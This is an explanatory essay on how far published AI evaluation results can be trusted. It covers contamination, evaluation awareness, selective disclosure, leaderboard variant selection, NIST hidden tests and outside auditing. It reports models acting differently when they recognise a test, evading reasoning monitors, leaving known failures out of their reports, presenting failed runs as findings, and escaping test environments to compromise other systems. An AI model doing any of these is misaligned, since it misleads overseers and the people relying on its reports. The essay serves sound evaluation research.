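All these calculations assume that the test is a fair sample of real work. Contamination, the leak of test items into a model's training data, is one reason it may not be. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items have leaked, and a model that would otherwise score 70% gets all 20 right. It will score 76% on average (20 plus 70% of the other 80).

Contamination can raise apparent consistency even more, because a model may repeat a memorised answer on every run. If the erratic agent had memorised those 20 items, it would pass about 33 tasks on all five runs instead of 17. Repeating a test is a good way to detect erratic behaviour, but it doesn't help detect contamination.

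Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to the benchmark without copying any questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, an American college admission test. The model may gain real skill, but its score will then be a poor guide to how well it does work it hasn't practised. An agent with web access may even look up the answers during the test.

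New or hidden test questions are the best protection. The shop can draw plenty of them from last month's customer messages, as long as the vendor hasn't used those messages to adjust the agent.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI uses the word for GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The model also scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Such results show that a model can do the tasks in the test, but not whether its failure rate is low or very low. On a 50-item test, an agent that fails 1% of tasks and one that fails 0.1% will both get full marks more than half the time.

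As real mistakes become rarer, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of the apparent failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks and could verify only one. It judged three to be flawed and lacked enough information about the other four. A bad key can also distort measures of reliability. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident about correct answers that had been marked wrong.

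### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour outside them. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of that model's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a news site. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of it, according to Mowshowitz's list of highlights from the system card.

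If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its published failure rate will be lower than its rate in real use, and the gap could be modest or very large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks, never breaks it when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises 41% of tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of about 1.2%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.1%, a twentieth of the real rate.

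Evaluators usually detect a model's awareness of being tested from its written reasoning, so they miss any awareness it doesn't write down. According to the same highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore argues that GPT-6.2's similar scores on most alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the scores alone cannot establish it, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

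Test awareness is a smaller problem for the furniture shop, because an agent that misapplies the 30-day refund rule will probably do so whether or not it recognises the test. It is a greater threat to tests of honesty and obedience, where a model might behave correctly only when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators can make such tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

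### A different setup and a newer model

Even an honest result on fresh questions applies only to the setup tested, and the one in use may be safer or less safe. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. To make the comparison fair, it used a generic harness and left out the automatic reviews and confirmation rules that users of its Codex and ChatGPT Work products normally get. Astra caused the fewest bad outcomes of the models tested, and even fewer with the default protections on. A company that uses those products may therefore see fewer problems than the comparison suggests. A vendor that builds its own agent on the model has to check whether it has equivalent protections.

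A model may change soon after it is tested. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, released two cheaper models later that month. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published on 7 October, covers updated versions of both. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 26 October for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the card for GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. A customer who took three months to choose from this family could have been reading about a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

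A newer model can be better on average but worse at something the customer depends on. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A shop's agent, for example, might tell a shopper that a refund is on its way and leave out that the payment system has rejected it.

The model's surroundings also change, even when the model does not. The shop might rename a field in its order database or extend its refund period for Christmas. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time. Their tests of changed data formats gave reassuring results, but the changes were fairly mild.

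### Index scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with their results on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Its researchers mark these results by hand against the standards they expect of an employee, using a rubric, or list of requirements, for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

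In the October round, which had 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, meaning that they met about two-thirds of the individual requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models completed 65% of the tasks. A person who handed in any of that work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision, so by the definition of reliability, the models did not perform "as required" on any task.

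Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of these six newer models met the employee standard either, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A company that chose a model for its high index score would still have needed people to check and correct the model's work.

A single index can also conceal differences between fields. Lee found this with the two leaders of the October round in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Small leads on the index are also fragile. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1's overall score as 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead.

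Ordinary benchmarks often leave out the judgement that work tasks require, because it is hard to mark. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran might have passed this work.

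Epoch used only 11 tasks, so one or two could account for much of the difference between two models' averages. If that difference varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for a 10-point lead would run from about −3 to 23 points, which would not establish that the leader was better. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are harder than Epoch's work as a whole.

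A model's strengths also vary by field in larger tests of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. So Epoch's study is good evidence that a model can top an index and still fall short at real work, but it does not show which model would suit a sofa shop.

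### What a published result can support

Published results are most useful for comparing models that took the same test under the same conditions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The flagging system probably made similar errors on both models, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either count, though less so if Astra is better at hiding misbehaviour from the system. The result gives a company that already uses Sol for similar coding work a reason to try Astra, but it does not predict how often either model would misbehave as a refund agent.

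A buyer can usually learn more from a bad result than from a good one, because a single confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, while no number of successes can rule it out. When several models share a weakness, an agent built on any of them may well have it too. On τ-bench, for example, wrong refunds were the most common violation for old and new models from three developers. An agent's vendor may have corrected this problem with better instructions or a calculator, but it should be able to demonstrate the fix.

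Known weaknesses also help a buyer decide what to test. The furniture shop could take a hundred real refund requests, have someone reword each one, and run both versions five times in a copy of its order system. It could then count how many requests the agent handled correctly on every run, and list the wrong amounts separately. In some runs, it could make the payment tool fail and check whether the agent tells the customer.

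How good the results need to be depends on what happens after the agent decides. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working unsupervised. If the agent only drafts refund decisions and an employee approves them, many of its mistakes will take a minute to fix. The shop could begin that way and record how often the employee has to correct a draft. If the employee read 300 drafts in a row and corrected none, the shop would have evidence from its own customers that the error rate is probably below 1%.

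## Selective publication and independent checks

A buyer who runs no tests sees only the results that someone decided to publish. If a vendor tested its agent on refunds, fraud and rude customers but published only the refund score, the buyer cannot know that the other two results exist. Economists have argued that sellers gain little from withholding results, because buyers will assume the worst.

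### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, published versions of the argument in 1981. Suppose five vendors know that their agents score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the same test. If none of them publishes, buyers have to treat each agent as if it scored the average, 70. The vendors with 90 and 80 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the other three average 60, so the vendor with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the vendor with 60 publishes. The vendor with 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, but buyers can work out its score because it is the only one that hasn't published.

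Something like this seems to happen with capability scores. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published capability tests, although no law required it. Safety results are much rarer. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine models had such results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The article gives no figure for other countries, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers are unusually secretive. But so many companies would be unlikely to publish so little about safety for so long if that drove many customers away.

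One explanation is that customers choose models on price and ability and don't ask about safety. The argument also assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, which requires buyers to be able to verify what sellers publish. If the vendor that scored 50 can claim 90 unchecked, the vendor that really scored 90 gains little by publishing. This assumption often fails in AI. The *Evaluation Cards* audit found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

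Disclosure must also place little burden on vendors. Suppose that publishing is equivalent to losing 12 points for each vendor. The vendor with 80 still publishes, but the vendor with 70 would end up with 58, less than the 60 that buyers assume for the silent group. Three of the five vendors therefore stay silent. Publishing a bare score is almost no burden, but a convincing score may require an expensive comparison with human experts or details that help competitors.

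Readers must also notice omissions. If half of all buyers don't, and assume a silent vendor has the average score of 70, while the other half assume 55, buyers' estimates average 62.5. The vendor with 60 therefore does better by keeping quiet. Omissions are hard to notice in AI because developers choose different tests, so readers have no common list to check a system card against.

Finally, buyers must know that the seller has a result to hide. The Chinese developers may have tested their models privately or not at all, and outsiders can't tell which. The furniture shop can reduce this doubt by asking the vendor in writing which tests it ran but did not publish. Answering falsely is a bigger legal risk for the vendor than leaving a result off its website.

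### The best of 27 tries

A developer can also mislead readers with an accurately reported result. Suppose it makes 27 variants of an agent, each with a true success rate of 80%. It tests each variant on a separate sample of 200 messages, which gives each score a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Some variants will score above 80% by luck and others below, and the developer publishes the highest score.

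If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true rate. The developer will therefore publish about 85.6% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The first few extra tries add the most:

| Variants tested | Average overstatement, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points |
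| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.0 points |

A confidence interval from the winning run does not correct for this, because the formula is valid only if the developer ran one test and reported it. The overstatement is smaller if all the variants answer the same 200 messages, since an easy or hard sample then affects them all. If the variants really differ, the winner is probably better than average, but its score is still likely too high. The developer can fix this by testing the winner once more on new messages and publishing only that second score.

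### The Leaderboard Illusion

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By its own count, it had collected more than 3 million votes by May 2025. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports, in which the chance that one player beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

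*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once under false names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they did not release. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories.

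To find out how much a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine rivals in between. Private testing also lets a company collect the prompts that visitors send to its models. When the researchers went from testing one variant to three, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

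Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as it had capacity for. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

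The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a weak guide because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The intervals for the identical copies suggest a figure in between. They extend about 20 points either way, so the standard error is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points. That would be enough to pass several rivals, but not to turn a mediocre model into a leading one.

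Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. But the winning variant is the one Arena's visitors prefer, and it may not be the best at handling refunds. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first response didn't address the withheld scores. The public could use those scores to judge how reliably a company builds good models.

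Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that a company tested privately and then released has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not specify how many are enough. New votes reduce the bias. If Arena pools them with the old ones, a 20-point overstatement based on 3,000 votes falls to 10 points after 3,000 new votes and to 2 points after 27,000 new votes.

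Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has a fair reason to keep publicly unavailable models off its main list, but it could still print the number of variants tested next to the winning variant's score so that readers could correct for the selection themselves.

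### NIST's hidden tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, deals with both leaked questions and withheld scores. NIST (2026) published a road map for the programme on 24 July. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST runs on the hidden data with the same scoring rules for everyone.

According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the website lists results for all submitted systems with the name of the organisation that submitted them, so if a company entered 27 variants, readers could count them. The leaderboard will also include measures of uncertainty. However, NIST may leave some models out, because the road map refers to results for each "eligible" model and does not define the term. Taking part is also voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away, or test its variants elsewhere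 and enter only the best.

The programme opened with three tests, each of which gives the model images and text and asks for a written answer:

| Test | Trials | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost that depends on the kind of detection error |

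At launch, NIST had results from a single model, which the overview lists only as "Example Model 1". NIST plans to grow in four phases and aims eventually for hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the phases. NIST's *FAQs* state that a result is not an endorsement and that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

A trade association could make the programme useful to shops by collecting a few thousand refund requests from its members, removing the customers' details and offering the requests to NIST as a test. NIST chooses early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, and a task with three possible outcomes should be fairly easy to score.

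### What an outside evaluator needs

A hidden test can check a score, but many claims in a system card concern safeguards, monitoring or what happened during training. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, says outside assessment of such claims can confirm a developer's findings, add an independent method and supply expertise that the developer lacks. However, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators they use.

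The value of an outside test depends first on the tester's access to the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outsiders mostly test models after the developer has added safeguards. A model that refuses a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, and someone who gets past the safeguards could obtain the answer. Testing only the safeguarded version therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one whose safeguards usually block it.

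Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, describes recent cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and nobody outside could have discovered or verified it. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but Holz's examples support its point about timing.

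Evaluators also need time, because a hurried tester may mistake poor prompting for a model's lack of ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Apollo, METR and the US government's AI testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

An independent evaluator must be able to publish a bad result without losing money or work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that frontier AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.

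Conditions like these leave some pressures on evaluators in place. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. An evaluator whose reputation depends on early access to new models has a reason to soften a harsh report even if its fee is fixed. His example is invented, so it shows a gap in the rules rather than a biased report. Staufer and colleagues found that few reports explain who chose and paid the evaluator, so readers can seldom check for these pressures themselves.

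Evaluators' right to publish matters because a developer that can block reports can choose which ones readers see. If it hires five evaluators and releases only the most favorable report, readers face the same problem as when a developer tests five private variants and publishes only the best result. In its letter, the forum therefore asks for evaluators to have full editorial control and for disclosure of each evaluator's methods, access and terms.

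Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Access is also useful only as a way to get evidence, which is the point of the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend three months inside a company and report only that the staff had cooperated fully. Readers would still need to know which claim the evaluator tested, how, and what result would have contradicted it. Cotra (2026) describes an earlier problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone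 could cleanly verify or disprove, so an auditor may have nothing definite to check. For example, an auditor could use payment records alone to check the claim that "the agent has never paid out more than €100 without approval", but would struggle to check that "the agent is safe with customers' money".

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can describe a week of sending prompts to a finished model or a year of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

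| Level | What the auditor can examine | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and more of the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
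| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information could include the model's internals, training processes, computing power use, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor would see more of it at higher levels. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

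In the refund agent example, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the agent and read the logs the vendor provides. At AAL-2, it might also interview support staff and take its own sample from the vendor's records. At AAL-3, it would look at everything that affects refunds, including software the vendor never mentioned. At AAL-4, it would need a way to establish that the vendor had not kept a second set of logs. Proving that nothing is hidden is far harder than checking what the vendor discloses, which helps explain why nobody can yet offer the top level.

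Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure isn't enough on its own, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also call for waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and for a body that audits the auditors. Some contributors have a conflict of interest because they work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and AIUC, which strengthens the case for auditing the auditors.

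An audit's level describes only how closely the auditor looked. A company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and fail it badly, so a vendor that advertises the level without the auditor's conclusion leaves out the more useful information. The same applies to a developer that advertises only that it has had its compulsory audit in Illinois.

### What companies do with bad findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what happened after outside evaluators published their findings. Its researchers collected 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation groups had published since March 2023. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and involved a possible safety hazard. The researchers judged 179 of these to be significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86%,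 they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

A company counts as having responded only if it described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited it to the finding. A developer that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced a fix without naming the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Evaluators may also have reported some faults privately, and those the company repaired before release might never have appeared in a public report. The share of significant risks that companies actually ignored is therefore probably below 86%, perhaps well below.

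Readers cannot tell a fault that a developer fixed without announcing it from one the developer ignored. A buyer who finds an outside report of a weakness, such as agents obeying instructions hidden in a customer's message, should therefore assume that the weakness remains until a test of the current version shows otherwise.

Governments seldom made up for the lack of a response. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action. They suggest borrowing formal response and follow-up procedures from industries such as food, medicines and transport. For example, when America's transport safety investigators send a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to answer in writing and must give its reasons if it refuses.
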